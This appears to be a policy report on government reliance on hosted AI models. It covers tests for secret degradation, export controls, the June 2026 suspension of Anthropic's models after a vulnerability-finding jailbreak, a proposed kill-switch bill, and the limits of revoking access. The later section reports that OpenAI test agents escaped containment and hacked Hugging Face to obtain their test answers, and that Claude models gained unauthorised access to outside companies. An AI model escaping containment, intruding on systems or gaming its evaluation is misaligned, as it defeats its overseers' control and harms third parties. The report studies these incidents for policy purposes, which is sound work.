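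Secrecy also makes customers distrust a service even when the supplier has not tampered with it, because models give poor answers for many innocent reasons. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts how faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 degraded up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. A government in a trade dispute with Washington at the time might well have suspected a sanction, and Anthropic would have struggled to prove otherwise. Once a supplier has admitted to secretly weakening answers, customers have reason to suspect it whenever quality drops. Their suspicion can extend to the supplier's safety claims. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the Fable 5 policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

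### How a customer can test for secret degradation

The most direct test for degradation is a fixed, private set of tasks with known answers, drawn from the customer's own work. The customer runs the tasks when the service begins and repeats them regularly to see whether the score falls.

Suppose a ministry has 400 such tasks and its model normally solves 80 per cent of them. The difference in score between two runs will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400), or 2.8 percentage points. If the supplier rerouted every request to a model that solved 60 per cent, the score would drop by 20 points and the ministry would almost certainly notice. If the supplier rerouted one request in ten, the score would drop by only 2 points, which is within the normal variation. The ministry would need about 7,200 tasks for a 2-point drop to equal three standard deviations.

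Regular benchmarking costs money, though not much for a government. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that one volunteer project, which tested five models four times a day, closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper presents a far cheaper method, which sends a model the single letter "x" every hour and records the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Almost any change to the weights shifts these probabilities slightly. The researchers monitored 189 hosted services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

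Only 23 per cent of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, reveal these probabilities. The method in the 2026 study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which a model is almost evenly split between two possible first words, so that even a tiny change to the model alters how often each word appears. The team monitored 53 services for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents a year for each service.

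Both methods can detect a change but can't identify its cause. A new graphics driver can trigger them as easily as a deliberate act. They would also probably miss a safeguard like the one in Fable 5, which didn't affect answers on other subjects. Random sampling would do little better. If 0.03 per cent of traffic is affected, a sample of a thousand ordinary requests would contain an affected one less than a third of the time. A government that fears degradation on a particular subject, such as naval engineering, has to include that subject in its private tasks.

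A supplier could also recognise the test questions and use the full model only for those. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test to detect providers that use a substitute model for only some answers. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, then counts the unusually surprising ones. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, it usually detected a provider that replaced a tenth of the answers. But it detected nothing when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. The test also requires the advertised model's weights, so a government renting an open-weight model from a cloud company could use it, but a customer of Claude or GPT could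 not.

### The safety cost of withholding fixes

If a supplier stops sending security fixes because it worries that a foreign government will misuse its model, the government still has the model, but the model's safeguards become out of date. Anyone who learns a way around them, including a criminal with a stolen password, can keep using it. By trying to punish or restrain the customer, the supplier has made the model more dangerous.

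Developers need to keep repairing safeguards after release. Anthropic told Goldman that it was refining Fable 5's classifiers "to respond to new threats". In June the company was sending blocked biology requests to Opus 4.8, and it later switched them to the newer Opus 5, as its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes. Anthropic justified blocking legitimate work by saying that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Because the classifiers are separate from the main model, a supplier can improve them without delivering a more capable model.

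This problem mostly concerns sealed and air-gapped deployments. A hosted customer uses safeguards on the supplier's servers, and the supplier would have to keep an outdated version running to withhold a fix from that customer alone. When the model runs on the customer's premises, a supplier with safety concerns would do better to keep providing fixes and withhold only the next model. If the danger is too great for that, suspension at least stops the model, provided the supplier is able to suspend it.

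Customers may also refuse the supplier's fixes. The same update that repairs a safeguard can add a restriction or an expiry date, so a government that fears degradation might prefer to keep the version it has already tested. The threat of degradation can therefore leave known flaws unfixed even if the supplier never degrades the model.

### The F-35 comparison

The F-35, an American stealth fighter that many allied air forces fly, shows how much power a supplier can have without a kill switch. In early March 2025, after the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, European newspapers asked whether Washington could disable the jets remotely. Belgium's chief of defence saw no indication that it could, and the Swiss defence ministry denied it. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the programme said, "There is no kill switch." Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer,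 carried the statement on its site under the title *There Is No Kill Switch*. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch* pointed out that Canada and Portugal, which were publicly reconsidering their purchases that month, had not mentioned a kill switch. Breaking Defense described the denial as a sign of real concern abroad about American control of the programme.

No evidence has emerged that the denial was false, but the jets depend on American support in other ways, which TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* describes. Many electronic components are sealed, and the customer must send them to designated facilities for repair. A cloud-based network manages spare parts and loads mission data onto each aircraft before it flies. This data helps the jet identify threats and plot a route that avoids enemy radar, and it relies on work done at US facilities.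 Customer countries pay for that work, but US policy bars them from running their own tests outside the continental United States. TWZ concludes that without this support, a fleet would quickly start to become unusable, and any jets still flying would have much weaker capabilities.

Even the US Air Force does not fully control the F-35. It never obtained the rights to the aircraft's technical data, which has slowed repairs, according to *Allvin* (Losey, 2025). Israel is the only customer to have negotiated the right to operate outside the American network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, but it still needs parts from abroad. The United States expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles, and withheld aircraft that Turkey had already paid for.

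Like mission data, updates to an AI model have to keep pace with an adversary who changes methods. A promise that a model has no kill switch is therefore as limited as the Pentagon's promise about the jet. Even if the promise is true, the customer would still need to ask who will supply security fixes and new models during a dispute.

The comparison with the F-35 overstates the danger to a customer that holds a working copy of a model. An aircraft needs new parts to keep flying, while model weights do not wear out, although the chips that run them eventually fail. A model is also easier to replace. Justin Bronk, an air-power researcher at the London think tank RUSI, estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35. A government that already has the chips could install an open-weight model far sooner. A customer with only hosted access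 is more exposed than an F-35 operator, because once cut off it would have no model to run while it looked for a replacement.

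## The legal power to cut off access: export controls and the June 2026 suspension

A developer can cut off a customer's access to a hosted model within minutes, and in June 2026 the US government used export law to force one developer to do so. Congress wrote that law for goods, designs and files that one party transfers to another. It is still unsettled whether the law also covers someone abroad using a model on an American server.

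### How US export law works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US government control exports of "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Whether a company needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The regulations still apply to an American item after it leaves the United States. Sending it on to a second foreign country (a re-export) or changing its user or purpose within the same foreign country (an in-country transfer) can also require a licence.

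Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Permanent residents are exempt. If an Indian citizen on a work visa reads a controlled chip design in California, the law treats the design as having been exported to India. Export controls can therefore affect an AI company's own staff.

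Commerce usually imposes a new licence requirement by publishing a rule. It can act faster by sending an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly against shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step towards a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received one in 2025. Commerce does not publish the letters, so a foreign government may not learn that its supplier has received one until the service stops.

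### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to control AI models by public rule. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added entry 4E091 to the export control list, covering the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to do that many.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Companies based in the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could receive advanced chips and model weights with few restrictions. Most other countries, including Poland and Switzerland, faced limits on how many chips they could buy, and their companies generally needed a licence for controlled weights. The rule aimed to shut out the third tier, which consisted of countries under US arms embargoes, such as China and Russia.

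The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, expected the Trump administration to keep enough of the rule that companies should start planning for it. But in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation.

The Diffusion Rule was much more complicated than the order Commerce issued a year later, but a customer government could at least look up how the rule applied to it. The rule would have let a British company receive the weights of a leading American model, whereas the June 2026 order prevented a British civil servant from sending Fable 5 a question.

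### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine new models before release. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, Anthropic had to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. He gave no reason for the restrictions, though he cited laws against civilian technology reaching an adversary's military intelligence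 services. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

Under the order, Anthropic also had to bar some of its own researchers, who might have fixed the problem, from its best models while it worked on the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American laboratories at up to 70 per cent, and concluded that such a ban locks out most of their engineers. That probably overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are American citizens or permanent residents.

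Commerce partly lifted the restrictions on 26 June. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) quotes a second letter, in which Lutnick removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so the approved organisations in effect held a revocable licence.

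On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign cyber-defence partners had less certainty about access to Mythos 5. Although an export licence was no longer the obstacle, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) stated on 30 June that the company was still coordinating with the government over access to the model for a wider group of domestic and international partners.

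*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions that Lutnick set out in a letter for restoring access to the models: Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In its own list of commitments, Anthropic went further and promised the government early access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. A foreign customer's access now depended partly on whether Anthropic kept its promises to the US government, something the customer could not influence.

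### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides agree that the dispute began with a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. The two sides disagree about how dangerous this was and how Anthropic responded.

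Rozenshtein summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak gave access to a working cyber weapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when the company refused. Bove mentions a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

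On the night of the order, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But it said every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its own small models, and Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI. If so, cutting off Fable 5 denied Chinese intelligence services only what they could get at home.

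Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had a lot of money at stake, but some outside evidence supports its account. The day after the order, Ma (2026) reported that a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the findings told Fortune the research was not aimed at offensive use. The government has not published its own evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the under-secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. A member pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, and he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing body, S&P Global (2026) reports. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile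 with a finding that the original safeguards were too weak for the model to stay online, though the centre's view comes only through Anthropic.

Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

A different explanation would fit the law better. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials were partly worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos. With enough access, an adversary could train its own model to imitate Mythos's answers (distillation). The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue with it. If the report is true, it would explain why Lutnick relied on provisions about foreign military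 intelligence, and why access to Mythos 5 was restored first to a vetted list of American organisations. It would not explain why a new classifier for Fable 5 was so important to the settlement. On the public evidence, the jailbreak remains the better-supported explanation.

Hoefer distinguishes two tests that a government might apply in such cases. Under the first, it would ask whether a model adds materially to what an adversary can already do, which is essentially the test behind Anthropic's defence. Under the second, it would restrict any model with a sensitive capability, whatever else is available, because nobody can recall a capability after it has spread. Nearly every leading model could be restricted under the second test. Commerce has not announced which test it used, so neither developers nor their foreign customers can predict which model it might restrict next.

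### Do the controls cover weights, answers or use?

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. To apply either to Fable 5, Commerce has to show that a company exports something when a foreigner uses its model.

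The weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as technology, as the Diffusion Rule did, but hosted customers never receive them. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees and would leave a foreign ministry free to keep using the model. The June letter covered the models themselves, not just their weights or source code, and Mayer Brown considers this new. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. The definition does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, well before today's kind of AI model existed.

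Commerce could argue instead that the model's answers are the export. If Fable 5 gives a foreign user instructions for a controlled cyber weapon, those instructions may well count as controlled technology. An earlier Just Security article argued that leading models can probably already generate technical information that US law restricts, although lawmakers designed those restrictions for fixed information passing between known parties. Treating answers as exports fits the government's stated concern, but it supports banning only dangerous answers, not harmless uses such as translating a letter. To justify blocking all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, and that depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

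The broadest claim, that any remote use of a running model is an export, is the only one that fully supports Commerce's order, but it has the weakest basis in past practice. Commerce issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 concluding that using software over a network is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions for years, and Mayer Brown found that they were still on the bureau's website after the June order.

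Congress has also been considering whether to add this power. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate sponsors said in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Sen. Dave McCormick, 2025) that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce needs new authority. The bill is some evidence of this, but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has.

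The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would settle only part of the dispute. It covers a foreign person's access over a network to a controlled item in another location, if Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious national-security or foreign-policy risk. Commerce would still have to establish that a model, or its weights, is an item under the Act. If it did, the bill would let Commerce control ordinary hosted use by a foreign government. Commerce would have to inform two congressional committees of planned regulations but would not need their approval. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and Mayer Brown described it as still pending at the end of June.

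The order's geographical reach is also a problem. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person in every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. For hosted models, Commerce can reasonably answer that a ban limited to China might stop very little, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in Canada far more easily than he can obtain chips there. However, that argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service that a hostile state might find useful.

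In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but do not have to approve an is-informed letter, so cutting off an ally can require fewer departments than approving a sale to it.

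The courts have yet to settle these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in June to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded Commerce's authority. Commerce lifted the controls soon afterwards, which left little for a court to stop. Future challenges will be difficult because the 2018 Act exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the general law used to challenge federal agencies. Challengers would have to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. On the constitutional question, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as protected speech.

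Commerce's authority is much clearer when a developer ships a model abroad. Delivering weights to a ministry's data centre is an export in the ordinary sense, so Commerce can require a licence for the next delivery. The regulations also treat handing over a decryption key much like handing over the technology it unlocks, so Commerce could probably order a supplier to stop renewing the lease on a sealed deployment. But a ministry that already holds a working copy and keeps using it for the same purpose is not exporting or transferring anything. Published weights mostly fall outside the regulations, and Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can then work only at other chokepoints. The government's legal power is most doubtful over hosted access, where a cut-off is easiest to carry out.

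Legal doubts about the order gave customers little protection in June because Anthropic obeyed it at once, as most companies facing criminal penalties would. A government that relies on a hosted American model should assume that the Commerce Department can interrupt its access for at least as long as a lawsuit takes.

### From one letter to a licensing system

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. The government had asked for the limit and knew who the partners were. OpenAI agreed, but RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company objected to making such a process "the long-term default". The limit was temporary, and OpenAI has since released newer models to the public.

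The government's request drew on the executive order of 2 June, under which developers can give the government up to 30 days to assess a "covered frontier model" before they share it with trusted partners. Officials use classified tests to decide which models are covered, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Public release usually comes after the partner stage, so the total delay can exceed 30 days. The order explicitly bars the government from turning the review into a compulsory licence.

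Critics on the right and left think the voluntary framework has become a mandatory approval system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had created an involuntary approval system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, called the framework "voluntary" in name only. Conner made the same charge in the legal publication Lawfare in October.

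Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for their view. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer ignored the order's process, and that companies now knew this. A developer that declines a review has to consider that it might receive an is-informed letter. Anthropic is the only company publicly known to have received one for an AI model, but the letters are private, so there may have been others.

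The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but has kept it secret. The campaign group Protect Democracy has sued to obtain it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. A foreign government waiting for a new American model may now find that it is not on a list of trusted partners, with no published rule to consult and no formal order that anyone can challenge in court.

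### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would create a separate shutdown power. In its announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office complained that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. It also cited OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

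The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days. Developers would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

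The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after determining that a covered incident had occurred and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The developer would have to warn users as far as practicable. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request would not suspend the order. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

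The bill would create a clearer process than an is-informed letter, but it probably would not have authorised the June suspension. It defines a covered incident as interference with a shutdown, a model concealing its abilities or actions from a monitor, a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and the incident must happen outside structured testing. Amazon's researchers had deliberately tested Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody has reported that their work caused harm. The revenue test might also exclude a new model. Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025, so the bill would cover it only if "such technology" included Anthropic's earlier models or Homeland Security changed the definition.

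The Hugging Face incident does not clearly qualify either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the incident began inside a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the models broke out, but the bill does not settle the point.

For foreign governments, the duty to maintain a shutdown ability may matter more than the emergency power. The bill is unclear about whether that duty would cover copies running on a customer's own premises. If it did, American developers could no longer sell an air-gapped model that nobody outside could stop. Homeland Security would have to consider how developers make weights available when it updates the bill's definitions, and those updates could either include or exclude such copies. The bill also leaves Commerce's export powers intact, so two departments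 could cut off the same customer on different grounds.

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If the AI Kill Switch Act and the Remote Access Security Act have not become law by then, both will lapse, and their supporters would have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

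## Can revocation prevent catastrophic misuse?

Supporters of a shutdown power, including the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, defend it mainly on safety grounds. A supplier granting a licence cannot know what the model or the customer will be like a year later. If it can revoke access, it can correct a mistake, which it can't do once it has handed over the weights.

The supplier may have misjudged the model, since testers can miss a dangerous ability or a way round the safeguards, like the disputed jailbreak of June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski relay Anthropic's account that an early version of its strongest model found serious flaws in all the leading operating systems and browsers without human help. Once people learn to bypass the safeguards on such a model, anyone with an account can use it for attacks. The supplier may then have to withdraw it even from customers who have done nothing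 wrong.

A coup or an election may also put a ministry under the control of people the supplier would never have approved. If the model is hosted, the supplier can close the account they inherit, but if the weights were delivered, they inherit a working copy. A ministry can also lose control of its systems, as Costa Rica's government did in 2022, when a ransomware campaign led it to declare a national emergency. Intruders with similar access today might find the government's credentials for an AI model, perhaps one with fewer restrictions than the public version.

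The argument for revocation does not require it to work often. A supplier can restore access after a mistaken suspension, whereas a catastrophic attack is irreversible, so even a modest chance of preventing one could justify several false alarms.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

A model may also do something that neither the supplier nor the customer wants. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model, could carry out cyber-attacks. It had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the models were running as agents, which use software tools to work through a task by themselves. On 8 July some of them reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software packages. They guessed that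 Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they used exposed credentials and newly found flaws to break into its systems and download four private code repositories.

OpenAI owned the machines and could have stopped its models at any time, but its staff did not recognise the danger. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken over the package service, so they took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents found another way out the next day. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, and the company did not connect its own models with the attack until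 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down all work involving the research model and related models, except for one version that it found on 29 July.

OpenAI says the monitoring in its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. A customer government would normally receive a model with that monitoring, so the incident probably overstates the danger from a hosted model in ordinary use. But *AI models are escaping their cages*, an article on the website of Congressman Ted Lieu's office, reports that Anthropic also reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. A contractor had mistakenly connected those models to the internet.

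Woodward and Rogoyski treat the Hugging Face intrusion as a failure of containment, which any organisation can improve on its own machines without a supplier's off switch. A government that isolates its AI systems well will need the switch less often. But OpenAI believed it had isolated its test, and blocking the known routes held the agents back for only a few days. If a model behaved like this on a customer's network, shutting it down completely would be safer than removing one function at a time.

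### What has to happen before a cut-off helps

Revocation prevents harm only if the supplier detects the misuse, traces it to a customer, decides to act and cuts off access while there is still harm to prevent. The customer must also have no equally good model to turn to.

Suppliers can sometimes detect misuse of a hosted model. In September 2025 Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski describe this as the first publicly reported espionage campaign run largely by AI. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noted in March 2026 that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. However, the signs appear on the victim's network, and the victim may not know whom to tell.

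When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, after OpenAI found stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. OpenAI was not trying to hide anything, but a hostile government could hide its role by attacking from an account opened through a front company. Revoking its official licence would then interrupt legitimate work, such as a ministry's translation, without stopping the attack.

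A supplier can take longer to decide whether to revoke a licence than to detect misuse. Its staff may judge an early warning harmless, as OpenAI's did in June, and it will want better evidence before it accuses a government. Once it decides, it can cut off a hosted model within minutes, but a sealed model may keep running until its lease expires.

The customer can also switch to another model. Open-weight models are weaker at cyber-attacks than the best American ones, as the tests of Kimi K3 showed, but they immediately replace part of the lost capability. Trying again is also cheap. According to the National Cyber Security Centre, one full attempt at a simulated corporate attack cost about £65.

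### An illustrative estimate

Suppose that a customer's misuse causes harm at a steady rate for 30 days and that the supplier, if it detects the misuse, cuts off access on day 10. Detection succeeds half the time, and a substitute replaces 40 per cent of the lost capability. The share of the harm that revocation avoids, on average, is

0.5 × (20 ÷ 30) × 0.6 = 0.2, or 20 per cent.

The middle term is the share of the harm that has not yet happened when access ends, and the last term is the share of the capability that the customer cannot replace. These inputs are assumptions, but varying them shows which ones matter most.

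| Case | Chance of detection | Access ends | Harm lasts | Capability replaced | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | Day 10 | 30 days | 40% | 20% |
| Better detection | 90% | Day 10 | 30 days | 40% | 36% |
| Faster decision | 50% | Day 3 | 30 days | 40% | 27% |
| Sealed model with a newly renewed 72-hour lease | 50% | Day 13 | 30 days | 40% | 17% |
| Nearly equal substitute | 50% | Day 10 | 30 days | 90% | 3% |
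| Two-day attack | 50% | Day 10 | 2 days | 40% | 0% |

Revocation prevents none of the harm from a two-day attack, because the attack ends long before the supplier cuts off access. To prevent 20 per cent of the harm, the supplier would have to detect the attack, trace it and cut off access within 16 hours. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about two days, and OpenAI began containing its models a week later.

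The estimate understates how much harm revocation could prevent when a project does all its harm at the end. Someone designing a weapon with a model's help may hurt nobody until the work is finished, so a cut-off on day 10 could prevent all the harm if the project still needed the model and no substitute could complete it. If a substitute could finish the work 40 per cent of the time, revocation would avoid 30 per cent of the expected harm. But the user would keep whatever the model had already explained. The estimate also leaves out deterrence. A government that expects to lose a valuable model may decide against misusing it, though it has less reason to hold back if it has a good substitute or expects to avoid detection.

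### The cost of mistaken cut-offs

A supplier will sometimes cut off a customer that has done nothing wrong, and that customer's defenders will lose a tool they need. Woodward and Rogoyski give some evidence of AI's value to defenders. In July 2025 a Google AI agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, in time for engineers to fix it before attackers could exploit it. In IBM's annual survey, organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security saved an average of more than $2 million per breach. Those organisations may also be better run in other ways, so AI probably does not explain the whole difference. And because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, a few weeks without the best model may do little harm to a well-run agency.

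The estimate can include this loss. Suppose one serious case of misuse does 100 units of harm, of which revocation prevents 20 on average, and a mistaken cut-off causes 5 units of harm through attacks the government would otherwise have stopped. The supplier licenses 50 governments. Each year one of them misuses the model, and the supplier wrongly cuts off 2 per cent of the other 49, or about one. Revocation then reduces total harm by about 15 units a year, even though two out of every three cut-offs are mistaken.

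This result holds only if the supplier can cut off one customer at a time. A mistaken order that withdrew the model from all 50 governments would cause a loss of 250 units, more than revocation saves in twelve years. The June 2026 order was this broad in practice, and defenders in every allied country lost access.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025, Microsoft revoked a government customer's access because of how it used a product, suspending services to Unit 8200, an intelligence arm of the Israeli military. According to *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025), the unit reportedly began storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in 2022. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

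Journalists, rather than Microsoft, detected the misuse. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that its own earlier review had found no breach of its terms by the Israeli military. On 6 August the Guardian published a joint investigation with the Israeli magazine +972, based partly on intelligence sources. Microsoft then hired a law firm, which found evidence supporting parts of the report. The company announced the suspension on 25 September, 50 days after the article and about three years after the storage reportedly began.

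The suspension covered only particular subscriptions. The Ministry of Defence remained a customer for other software, cloud and AI services, including translation, and Microsoft continued to help protect Israel's networks. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms.

The suspension probably did not stop the surveillance. Berger reports that Israeli military officials told local media the unit had expected the move, backed up its data and suffered no operational damage, though they had an obvious reason to play down the loss. Israel Hayom (2025) reported that the unit had lost Microsoft's large-scale processing and AI analysis, and that moving to another provider, reportedly Amazon Web Services, would take time. In its final account, Microsoft says only that the ministry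 "apparently planned" to move the data to a competing cloud, and attributes this to public reporting. In the terms of the estimate, detection came very late and the substitute was probably almost as good. Microsoft did achieve the more limited aim of stopping its own services from supporting mass surveillance.

### Tarapur: replacing the supplier but keeping the safeguards

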